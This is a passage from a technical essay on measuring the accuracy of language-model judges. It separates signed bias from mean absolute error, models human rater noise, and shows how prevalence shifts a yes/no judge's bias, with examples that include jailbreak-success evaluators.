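|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Sentiment | 0.02 | 1.46 |
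| VADER | Sentiment | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Language-model judges (average) | Sentiment | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Perspective API | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | Toxicity | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Language-model judges (average) | Toxicity | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On sentiment, ranking the scorers by bias gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by MAE. TextBlob, which applies rules to a dictionary of emotional words, has the smallest bias and the largest MAE. Its over-ratings and under-ratings each average about 0.7 points (recomputed) and almost cancel out. A company could use TextBlob to estimate the average sentiment of sentences like these, but its score for a single sentence is typically four times further from the human rating than a language-model judge's score is.

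On toxicity, the classifiers do badly on both bias and MAE. Unlike TextBlob, Detoxify errs mostly in one direction, by under-rating toxicity. Its bias is 1.03 and its MAE is 1.31, so averaged over all items, under-ratings account for 1.17 points of the MAE and over-ratings for 0.14.

The rows for language-model judges aren't quite comparable with the others. Each classifier is a single scorer, but the 0.07 is the average absolute value of 120 separate biases, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.23 in size. Some judges were therefore as unbiased as TextBlob. Only 3% of the sentiment judges had an MAE above 0.5, so low bias was possible without large errors.

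A mean absolute bias is also easy to mistake for an MAE. In their abstract, Vaugrante and Hagendorff call most judges reliable because of a "mean absolute deviation of 0.11 points". That figure is a mean absolute bias over the two tasks, and the MAE over the same tasks is 0.49. Both appear in the paper, but someone who read only the abstract could think that a typical rating was within about a tenth of a point of the human one. The evidence does support the paper's conclusion for average scores.

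Part of the 0.49 comes from the rating scale. The human reference is an average, so it can be 4.4, while a judge on the 1 to 7 scale has to answer 4 or 5. If human averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect judge would be off by a quarter of a point on average. Consistent with this, the sentiment MAE was 0.41 and 0.42 on the two coarse scales, and 0.32 and 0.33 on the two finer ones.

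Current models can also rank differently on the two numbers. On toxicity, Qwen 3.8 27B had the largest mean absolute bias of the ten models, 0.23, but its MAE was about average, 0.60. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a smaller mean absolute bias, 0.16, but the largest MAE, 0.71.

### Turning accuracy and leniency into bias

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested the ten models on a yes/no task. Each judge received a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, along with the correct answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had to decide whether Gemini's answer was right. Each model judged 600 questions six times, using three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort.

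They report accuracy and "leniency", which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. Together these give the signed bias. If a judge's error rate is E and its leniency is L, its wrong acceptances are E × L of all items and its wrong rejections are E × (1 − L), so

signed bias = E × L − E × (1 − L) = E × (2L − 1)

For Gemini 3.7 Flash, E is 5.9% and L is 97.2%, so its bias is 5.9 × 0.944, or about +5.6 points. Here are five of the ten models, with all six designs pooled.

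| Judge | Error rate (the MAE) | Leniency | Signed bias in points (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.9% | 97.2% | +5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.7% | 78.9% | +2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7% | 58.6% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 44.2% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.4% | 41.1% | −0.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made 133 errors in 3,600 verdicts, so their MAEs are identical. Sonnet's errors were mostly wrong acceptances, while Haiku's were split more evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so Sonnet's bias is more than three times Haiku's.

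Leniency alone can make differences between models look alarming. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by 56 points in leniency but only 6 points in bias, because both models are usually right. GPT-5.5 had a leniency of 0% on the 124 questions where nearly all designs agreed, but it made only five errors there.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's bias averaged −0.4 points over three prompts, which is close to zero, but it was about +1.3 with the shortest prompt and −2.7 with the longest. Anyone who uses this judge has to choose a prompt, and will get the bias of that prompt rather than the average.

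Error and bias also favor different prompts when all ten models are pooled. The judges made 406 errors in 12,000 verdicts with the shortest prompt, 386 with the medium one and 475 with the longest. The corresponding biases are +2.1, +1.5 and +0.2 points (recomputed), so the medium prompt is the most accurate but the longest has the smallest overall bias. That +0.2 combines biases ranging from −2.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra to +4.9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

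These figures have a serious weakness, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge. The judges themselves supplied 553 of the 600 labels treated as correct, because the researchers accepted any verdict shared by at least 90% of the 60 judge designs. They resolved the other 47 by hand. If nearly all the judges accept a wrong answer, that mistake counts as a correct verdict, so the error rates could be too low and the biases could be wrong in either direction.

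The differences between the judges' biases are more reliable. Each bias is a judge's acceptance rate minus the labels' acceptance rate, so the labels' rate cancels out when you subtract one bias from another. Gemini 3.7 Flash's acceptance rate was 6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, whatever the correct labels are. Which judge is closer to the truth does depend on the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from another Gemini model.

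### When most of the gap is an offset

In the studies so far, a bias closer to zero often did not come with a lower MAE. In a smaller study it did, and the question there is how much of the difference in MAE comes from the difference in bias.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nine people also scored each response, and their average score is the human reference.

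| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| 95% interval for the bias | +20.3 to +25.7 | +7.0 to +12.0 |
| MAE | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Spread (recomputed) | 24 | 22 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Tiwari doesn't report the spread, but the confidence intervals imply it. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the bias, and the standard error is the spread divided by the square root of the number of responses. For LLaMA-3-8B, half the width of the interval is 2.71 and there are 300 responses, so the spread is 2.71 / 1.96 × √300, or about 24. For Qwen2.5-7B it is about 22.

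The two judges' errors have a similar spread around their own biases, and LLaMA-3-8B differs mainly in having a larger bias. The MAE formula for normally distributed differences comes within half a point of both published MAEs, so it can roughly estimate how much the larger bias matters. By this formula, LLaMA-3-8B would have an MAE of about 21 if it had Qwen2.5-7B's bias but kept its own spread. The difference in bias therefore accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the two MAEs.

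An offset is easier to remove than scatter, so LLaMA-3-8B is less bad than its raw error suggests. But removing the offset completely would still leave MAEs of about 19 and 17, and the correlations are too low for either judge to be much use for scoring single responses.

Tiwari also had each judge score every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B, the more biased judge, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repeated runs can reveal randomness in a judge's scores, but an offset appears in every run, so only a comparison with people can reveal it.

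Tiwari breaks down the MAE, but not the bias, by question type. LLaMA-3-8B did worst on mathematics, with an MAE of 36 on 60 responses, and the overall figures show that it over-rated these responses on average. Its under-ratings average only 2.3 points over all 300 responses, or about 700 points in total. Even if all those points came from the mathematics responses, under-rating would average 11.7 there. The bias equals the MAE minus twice the average under-rating, so the bias on mathematics must be at least 36 − 23.4, or about +13. It was probably much higher, since some of the under-rating must have come from other questions.

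These biases may differ in size for other target models. People probably gave low scores to many responses from such a weak model, which leaves a judge far more room to over-rate than to under-rate.

### Zero bias on the least reliable score

A single judge's errors can also differ greatly between parts of its assessment. *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models edit web pages from screen recordings. In each recording, someone asks aloud for a series of changes while pointing at the page with the cursor. The model returns an edited page, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each step with yes/no decisions.

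The decisions feed into three scores. Target grounding measures whether the model found the right part of the page, and edit fulfilment measures whether it made the change. Revision measures whether it correctly handled a request to undo or alter an earlier change. One person checked the judge by making the same decisions for 50 edited pages without seeing its answers.

| Score | Decisions | Disagreement (recomputed) | Kappa | Signed bias in points | Correlation |
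|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 122 | 31% | 0.337 | 0.00 | 0.361 |
| Target grounding | 650 | 24% | 0.502 | −1.00 | 0.867 |
| Edit fulfilment | 528 | 23% | 0.459 | −10.65 | 0.840 |

The disagreement is the MAE of the individual decisions, and it ranks the three scores in the opposite order to the bias. On revision, the judge disagreed with the person on 38 of 122 decisions but had no bias, because its mistakes in the two directions cancelled. It disagreed least often on edit fulfilment, where it was about 11 points too strict.

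The disagreement and kappa columns weight every decision equally, but Han and colleagues computed bias and correlation from each page's score, so a page with one revision counts as much towards the bias as a page with three. If the bias on edit fulfilment were the same per decision as per page, the judge would have wrongly rejected about 90 edits and wrongly accepted about 34.

For most purposes, edit fulfilment is still the better score. Its correlation of 0.840 means that pages the person rated higher usually got higher scores from the judge too, even though the judge's scores were too low. The judge's average revision score matches the person's for these 50 pages, but its score for any one page is a poor guide to what the person decided. Han and colleagues' conclusion that human and automatic judgments are broadly aligned therefore doesn't hold for revision, and they support it with the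 strong correlations on the other two scores.

The bias on edit fulfilment also affects the benchmark's headline score, because edit fulfilment makes up half of it. Revision makes up a fifth and target grounding a tenth. With those weights, the biases in the table lower the headline score by about 5.4 points (recomputed). The remaining fifth measures damage to the rest of the page, which the person didn't check. The two best models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, are 3.8 points apart. If the judge is equally strict with both, the bias doesn't change their order, but the check on 50 pages from four models is too small to establish that the judge is equally strict.

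A second test gives another reason to distrust the zero bias on revision. Han and colleagues had three judges score the same pages for 300 tasks. For pages from one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the average revision score was 9 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 75 from GPT-5.5. At most one of those averages can be within ten points of what people would have given. Nemotron made almost no edits, and some judges may treat a page that was never changed as one on which the change was undone. The human check included no pages from Nemotron, so the bias of 0.00 doesn't show which judge was right.

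## Choosing the human labels

One person supplied every human label in the check of the *Omni2Web* judge, so the judge's apparent strictness of about 11 points on edit fulfilment may partly reflect that person's leniency.

Educational testing has a standard way to separate the judge's part from the rater's. It treats a human score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average an item would get from an endless supply of raters from the same pool. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, apply this model to essay scoring. With it, the difference for one item becomes

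d = (judge score − true score) − rater error

Averaged over all items, the signed bias is the judge's own bias minus the mean rater error. Random rater errors that average to zero therefore add sampling variation but don't shift the signed bias. But if the raters are half a point harsher than the pool, the signed bias rises by half a point. Labelling more items with the same raters doesn't remove this shift, because their harshness affects every label.

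Random rater error raises the MAE. If it is unrelated to the judge's errors, the variance of d (the judge's score minus the human label) is the sum of the two error variances. Suppose the judge's errors and a rater's errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then d has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the MAE is 1.13. It would be 0.80 if the judge were compared with true scores.

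Yes/no labels are an exception, because random mistakes don't average to zero when one answer is much more common. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and raters mislabel a random 5% of all outputs. Of all outputs, they miss 0.5% and wrongly flag 4.5%, so they report 14% as harmful. A perfect judge would appear to have a bias of −4 points and an MAE of 5%. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters would reduce that false bias to about −0.6 points.

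### The noise floor

Because of rater error, even a perfect judge has an MAE above zero, called the noise floor. Averaging k raters divides the standard deviation of their error by √k, so with normal errors the floor is about 0.80 × (one rater's standard deviation) / √k. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for one rater.

| Raters averaged per item | MAE of a perfect judge | MAE of a judge as noisy as one rater |
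|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

The same judge gets a higher or lower MAE depending on how many people labelled each item, so two MAEs are comparable only if the human labels are about equally noisy.

Two raters differ from each other by 1.13 on average, since both make errors. An evaluator with two ratings per item can estimate the floor from that difference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports the MAE between human raters on four rating tasks. The floors below are calculated from those figures and are rough, because real ratings are mostly whole numbers and don't follow a normal curve.

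| Task | Scale | MAE between two raters | Floor, one rater | Floor, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion features | 1–6 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Summary quality | 1–5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Stars implied by a restaurant review | 1–5 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Prompt quality | 1–5 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A judge with an MAE of 0.6 against one rater could be nearly perfect at rating prompts, but on skin lesions the same MAE would be about twice what a perfect judge would get.

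### Why human agreement is a lax standard

Evaluators often say that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as closely as two people agree with each other. In the normal example, a judge can meet this standard with an MAE of 1.13 against one rater, while a perfect judge would have an MAE of 0.80. A judge whose only error was scoring every item 0.94 above its true score would also have an MAE of 1.13, so it would meet the standard.

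The standard becomes even looser if the evaluator compares the judge with the mean of five raters but keeps the 1.13 from a pair of raters. The judge's own errors could then have a standard deviation of 1.34, a third larger than a single rater's, and still meet it.

Correlations have the same problem. Loukina and colleagues simulated 10,000 essays with known true scores, 200 raters of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. The worst systems' errors were as large as the variation in the true scores, so by squared error those systems were no better than giving every essay the same score. They still correlated with the true scores at 0.71. The least reliable raters correlated with each other at only 0.40, which implies a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with the true scores. One of the worst systems would therefore correlate with such a rater at about 0.71 × 0.63, or 0.45, which is higher than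 the correlation between two such raters.

Subtracting human-human agreement from system-human agreement doesn't fix this. Loukina and colleagues compared one good system with pairs of raters from each quality group. The system always agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other, but the difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 depending on the raters. When different systems were tested against different raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on this measure.

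### Leaving one rater out

A fair comparison measures the judge and a person against the same reference, which must exclude that person's own score. With five raters, the method is to set one aside, average the other four, and compute the MAE of both the judge and the set-aside rater against that average. The next step is to repeat this for each rater and average the results. In the normal example, a single rater has an MAE of 0.89 against the average of the other four, a judge with equally large errors also has 0.89, and a perfect judge has 0.40.

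If the rater's own score stays in the reference, it pulls the reference towards that rater. The rater's MAE against the mean of all five is then 0.71, while an equally good judge's is 0.87, which makes judges look worse than they are.

Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out idea into a statistical test. They set aside one rater at a time and check, for each item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. Because the judge is cheaper, it can beat a rater even if it is closer less often, by up to 10 percentage points for crowd workers and up to 20 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters by a statistically significant margin. The test needs at least three raters and roughly 50 to 100 items.

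The test can pass a biased judge because it only counts how often the judge is closer than a single rater to the average of the remaining raters. Suppose a judge gives every item its true score plus half of one rater's standard deviation. If there are enough remaining raters that their average is close to the true score, this judge is closer than the single rater on 62% of items. It would pass easily with enough items, but a bias of that size can reverse a close comparison between target models.

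Counting wins can also favour a judge that barely tracks quality. Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024 on rating summaries. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, but they were at least as close as the expert's 62% of the time. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 but were at least as close only 48% of the time, and neither model passed the test. They attribute the mismatch between correlation and win rate partly to imbalanced labels, which also let a judge that always gives the same score do well on mean absolute error.

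The test also needs the same people to rate every item, but crowd workers often rate only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one rating per item with the judge's. It measures how much this changes agreement among the three ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judge passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%.

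Across 18 models and 20 data sets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On a data set about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90. The highest agreement for a panel that included a judge was 0.61, and every judge failed.

Passing the test means little when the human labelers barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their data sets of human preferences between AI outputs fall below this level, so a pass on those shows only that the judge is no worse than a panel whose members barely agree.

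### Subtracting the rater error

Essay-scoring researchers go further and estimate how well a judge would do against the true scores. Their measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than giving every item the average true score. Nobody can observe true scores, but two human ratings per item are enough to estimate their variance and the judge's mean squared error against them. PRMSE uses squared error because independent rater noise adds a fixed amount to it, which the evaluator can subtract.

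1. The mean squared difference between the two raters is 2.0. Each difference contains two rater errors, so the variance of one rater's error is half of that, 1.0.
2. The average of two ratings keeps half of this variance, 0.5.
3. The judge's mean squared error against the average is 1.4. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.9 against the true scores. RSMTool, an open-source package for evaluating scoring systems, makes the same subtraction and also handles items with different numbers of ratings.
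4. The variance of the averaged human scores is 4.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 4.0 for the true scores.
5. PRMSE is 1 − 0.9/4.0, or 0.78.

In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the correct value for one system was 0.80. The uncorrected version of the measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

The corrected squared error also helps to interpret an MAE. If the signed bias in the example is +0.3, its square accounts for 0.09 of the corrected squared error of 0.9. The remaining 0.81 is variance, so the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9. With normal errors, the judge's MAE would be 0.94 against the two raters' average and about 0.76 against the true scores, so rater noise accounts for almost a fifth of the MAE an evaluator would report.

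PRMSE is most useful for comparing judges validated on different data sets. It doesn't change the judges' order when they are checked against the same labels. It doesn't show the sign of the bias, and it assumes that rater errors average to zero, so it can't detect when the raters are harsh as a group. Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating it from at least 1,000 items with two ratings, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. A value above 1 is a sign that too few items have two ratings. Casabianca points out that there is no agreed pass mark.

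### How many raters, and how to combine them

The best way to allocate a fixed number of ratings depends on whether the signed bias or the MAE matters more. If the judge's errors and the raters' errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the signed bias is 0.045 with one rating on each of 1,000 items, compared with 0.077 with five ratings on each of 200 items. Adding items therefore improves the estimate of the signed bias more than repeating ratings does. Estimating the MAE, however, requires several ratings per item, at least on a subset large enough to estimate the rater error.

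Even if each item gets only one rating, several raters should share the items. If raters differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 0.5, labels from a single rater leave the estimate of the judge's bias uncertain by about half a point, however many items that person labels. Ten raters who share the items equally reduce this to 0.16. Evaluators should also assign raters to target models at random. If a lenient person rates one model and a harsh person rates another, the judge's bias will appear to differ between the two models.

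When each item has several ratings, the reference can be their mean or their median. The mean suits the signed bias because the bias against the mean equals the average of the biases against each rater. It also has less random error. With five raters and normal errors of standard deviation 1, a judge that always gave the true score would still have an average unsigned error of 0.36 against the mean and 0.43 against the median. The median is less affected by careless mistakes. If four people give an output a 2 and the fifth enters a 10 by accident, the mean is 3.6 but the median is still 2.

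When ratings are skewed, the choice between mean and median changes the bias. If five raters give 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, a judge that answers 1 is one point below the mean but matches the median. The effect can be extreme for yes/no labels. Suppose 40% of raters would call each comment in a set toxic. The average rater flags 40% of the comments, but a majority vote flags none. A judge that flags 30% has a bias of −10 percentage points against the average rater and +30 against the majority vote.

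Evaluators should choose how to combine the human labels before looking at the results, and the method should match how they will use the scores. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge also depends on this choice. It predicts the mean rating when their test measures closeness by squared error, and the majority vote when the test measures agreement on categories.

### What raters see and how they are trained

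Raters shouldn't see the judge's score before giving their own. If each rater moves 30% of the way towards it, every d shrinks by 30%. In the six-item validation set, the signed bias would fall from +0.5 to +0.35 and the MAE from 1.5 to 1.05, with no change in the judge. The raters would also agree more closely with each other, so the labels would look more reliable. The annotators who audited the *LongDS-Bench* judge worked without seeing its verdicts, so the verdicts couldn't have influenced their labels.

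Training raters on a shared rubric reduces their random error. Cutting one rater's standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 lowers the noise floor about as much as averaging nearly three untrained raters. But a rubric can shift everyone's scores in the same direction, so a new rubric may change the signed bias. The judge should get the same rubric, or the difference in instructions will show up as bias. If the rubric causes people and the judge to make the same error, that error cancels out of d, and no comparison with these labels can reveal it.

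### When several answers are defensible

True scores are less meaningful when raters disagree for good reasons. A comment may be toxic in one context and friendly in another, and a rater who sees both readings has to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues argue that people and judges may choose differently even when they find the same answers reasonable. They compare the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

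Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 30% choose "toxic". Another 30% of the others would have accepted it as a second answer, so 51% find it reasonable. Judge X chooses "toxic" in 30% of repeated runs, which matches the forced choices, but never accepts it as a second answer. Judge Y chooses it in only 10% of runs but accepts it as a first or second answer in 51%, which matches the share of raters who find it reasonable. If a filter blocks comments that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, only judge Y makes the right decision.

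Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the relevance of summaries. They asked each judge for forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For each measure of agreement with people, they then checked how well the top-ranked judge filtered outputs and estimated how common a property is. The error in that estimate is a signed bias, although they mostly report its size.

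Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In an example Guerdan and colleagues published with their code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but forced-choice agreement ranked it fourth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, describes a larger failure when choosing a judge of summaries' fluency. One common agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge with the least bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

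The experiment's main weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues didn't collect response sets from people. They reconstructed the sets from existing forced choices by assuming that a certain share of raters who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of shares, based on how the judges behaved, but used the same share for every item in a task and never assumed that raters who gave the positive answer would also have accepted the negative one. The experiment shows that using forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge under plausible assumptions, but not how often that happens with real raters.

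Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, evaluators can collect response sets. These may be easier than a forced choice on yes/no questions, but they probably take longer when there are many options. For an existing data set, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings are enough to estimate how people turn one into the other.

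Raters may also disagree because they belong to groups with different views. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of raters, Omar and colleagues found that a judge following the larger group usually passed their test, while one following the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest testing the judge against each group separately. Signed bias should also be measured separately for each group, because a judge's differences from two groups can cancel out when averaged together.

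The framework of Guerdan and colleagues covers discrete answer options but not continuous scores. On a numerical scale, an evaluator could ask raters for a range of acceptable scores and count an error only when the judge's score falls outside it. This rule is reasonable for the MAE but can hide a bias. If people accept anything from 5 to 7 and the judge always gives 7, it makes no errors, yet its average is a point above the middle of the range. The signed bias should therefore still use a single reference score for each item.

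## Choosing the items

A judge's signed bias can differ from one set of items to another, even if the human labels are perfect and the judge never changes. If the judge over-rates poor outputs and under-rates good ones, its average difference from the human labels depends on how many of each the evaluator picked. A bias of +2 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items were used.

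### How prevalence changes a yes/no judge's bias

The effect is easiest to calculate for a yes/no judge. Suppose a judge flags harmful outputs, and we treat the human labels as correct. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it doesn't flag. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful.

False alarms can come only from harmless outputs and misses only from harmful ones. As shares of all items, they are the mean over-rating and the mean under-rating:

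O = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

U = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence

The signed bias is the difference between these terms, and the MAE is their sum:

signed bias = (1 − specificity)(1 − prevalence) − (1 − sensitivity)(prevalence)

MAE = (1 − specificity)(1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity)(prevalence)

Here is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85.

| Prevalence | False alarms (O) | Misses (U) | Signed bias in points | Error rate (MAE) |
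|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.25% | 0.5% | +13.75 | 14.75% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 5.0% | +2.5 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 | 12.0% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 8.0% | −5.0 | 11.0% |

An evaluator who validates this judge on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs finds a bias of only 2.5 points. If the judge then scores a model that produces harmful output 5% of the time, the judge flags 18.75% of the outputs, almost four times the true rate. About three quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless.

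The error rate can barely change even when a change in prevalence shifts the bias substantially. As prevalence rises from 0 to 100%, the bias falls by the sum of the two error probabilities (0.15 + 0.10, or 25 points), while the error rate changes only by their difference (5 points). A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is wrong on 10% of items at every prevalence, but its bias falls from +10 points to −10.

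The bias is zero at only one prevalence, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 60% for the judge in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the same formula and an example with a specificity of 0.70, where the bias changes sign at 75%. In both cases, the judge over-counts at lower prevalences and under-counts at higher ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also covers judges that choose between two answers. Prevalence is then the share of comparisons in which people prefer model A. If people prefer A 70% of the time, and the judge picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time regardless of which model wrote it, A's win rate according to the judge is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The same judge would have no bias if the two models were equally good, but here it understates A's lead.

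### One evaluator on two sets of responses

The same effect appears in published data. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) introduced a jailbreak evaluator called the semantic reconstruction game. A language model is given only a response and writes the request that the response would answer. The model compares this reconstruction with five decoy requests, one at a time, and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither. The response counts as a successful jailbreak if the reconstruction is picked in most of the comparisons.

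Davis and colleagues ran the game with three small models on two sets of human-labelled responses. Successful jailbreaks make up 21% of the 1,361 responses from the StrongREJECT study and 45% of the 596 from HarmBench. The figures below come from the researchers' counts of hits and errors.

| Model running the game | Sensitivity, 21% set | Sensitivity, 45% set | Specificity, 21% set | Specificity, 45% set | Bias, 21% set | Bias, 45% set |
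|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 70% | 71% | 91% | 93% | +0.6 | −9.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 66% | 64% | 89% | 91% | +1.0 | −11.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57% | 39% | 91% | 95% | −2.3 | −25.2 |

With Gemma and Qwen, the game's sensitivity and specificity hardly differ between the sets, but its bias goes from about zero to around −10 points. Nearly all of that change comes from prevalence. The formula predicts a bias of −9.7 points at 45% prevalence when given Qwen's sensitivity and specificity from the first set.

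Davis and colleagues call the game deliberately conservative because it tends to miss jailbreaks rather than raise false alarms. This is true on HarmBench, but on the StrongREJECT responses, the game produced slightly more false alarms than missed jailbreaks when run by Gemma or Qwen. If only 5% of attacks succeeded, the Qwen version would overstate the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Someone who relied on the game to keep reported rates low would therefore get inflated rates when testing a well-defended model.

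The formula can fail when a judge's sensitivity changes between sets. Ministral's results on the first set predict a bias of −14.6 points on the second, but the actual bias was −25.2 because its sensitivity fell from 57% to 39%. Sensitivity is an average over harmful outputs, some of which are harder to recognise than others. On a third set of responses, the game run by Qwen recognised 62% of substantive harmful answers but only 39% of incomplete ones. A change in the mix of harmful outputs can therefore change the bias even when prevalence stays the same.

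### A low MAE from a judge that finds almost nothing

When bad behaviour is rare, a judge can get a low MAE by almost never reporting it. Davis and colleagues compared their game with two other evaluators, one that asks a model whether the response complies with the request and one that uses the StrongREJECT rubric. Here are the results when Qwen ran all three.

| Evaluator | Set | MAE | F1 | Jailbreaks found |
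|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 21% jailbreaks | 0.191 | 0.07 | 10 of 291 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 21% jailbreaks | 0.384 | 0.29 | 51 of 291 |
| Reconstruction game | 21% jailbreaks | 0.152 | 0.64 | 191 of 291 |
| Direct question | 45% jailbreaks | 0.439 | 0.03 | 4 of 270 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 45% jailbreaks | 0.407 | 0.35 | 61 of 270 |
| Reconstruction game | 45% jailbreaks | 0.216 | 0.73 | 172 of 270 |

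The MAE uses each evaluator's graded score where it has one, such as the share of comparisons the reconstruction won. F1 uses the final yes/no verdict.

On the first set, the direct question's MAE was only 0.04 higher than the game's and half the rubric's, but it found just 10 of 291 jailbreaks. It made about 288 mistakes, compared with 291 for a judge that never flags anything. On the second set it made 270 mistakes, exactly as many as a judge that never flags. It was about equally useless on both sets, but its MAE more than doubled on the second because jailbreaks were more common there.

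The rubric's MAE is high partly because Qwen scored refusals at around 0.4 when they should have scored zero. The same rubric had an MAE of 0.077 on these 1,361 responses in the original 2024 study. The difference is most likely due to the small models that Davis and colleagues used.

F1 is low for a judge that finds nothing, but it depends on prevalence and can be high for a judge that flags too much. A judge that flags every response has an F1 of 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence), which is 0.35 on the first set and 0.62 on the second. Prefix matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal at the start as a jailbreak, had an F1 of 0.74 on the second set, slightly higher than that of the game run by Qwen. But prefix matching overstated the success rate by 19 points on that set and by 52 points on the first. Sensitivity and specificity are better figures to publish because readers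 can use them to work out the bias at whatever prevalence they expect.

### The ends of a rating scale

Rating scales have a similar problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge's errors can only be too high on outputs that people scored 1 and too low on outputs they scored 5. Even a judge that errs at random will therefore look lenient on a weak model and strict on an excellent one.

A judge may also avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. People made the drawings, but the task is otherwise the same as judging an AI model's output. Scores run from 0, for a drawing unrecognisable as a clock, to 5. The researchers chose 597 drawings, with about 100 at each score.

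GPT-5's overall error was low, with an MAE of 0.67 and 92% of its scores within one point of the human score. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Based on the paper's counts, its bias was +0.7 or more on the drawings scored 0 and −0.96 or lower on those scored 5.

Any imperfect judge would show some of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional image classifier on the same kind of drawings, and it erred towards the middle on 25.6% of items, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant, but the classifier's result shows that much of the pattern can occur without a special reluctance to give extreme scores.

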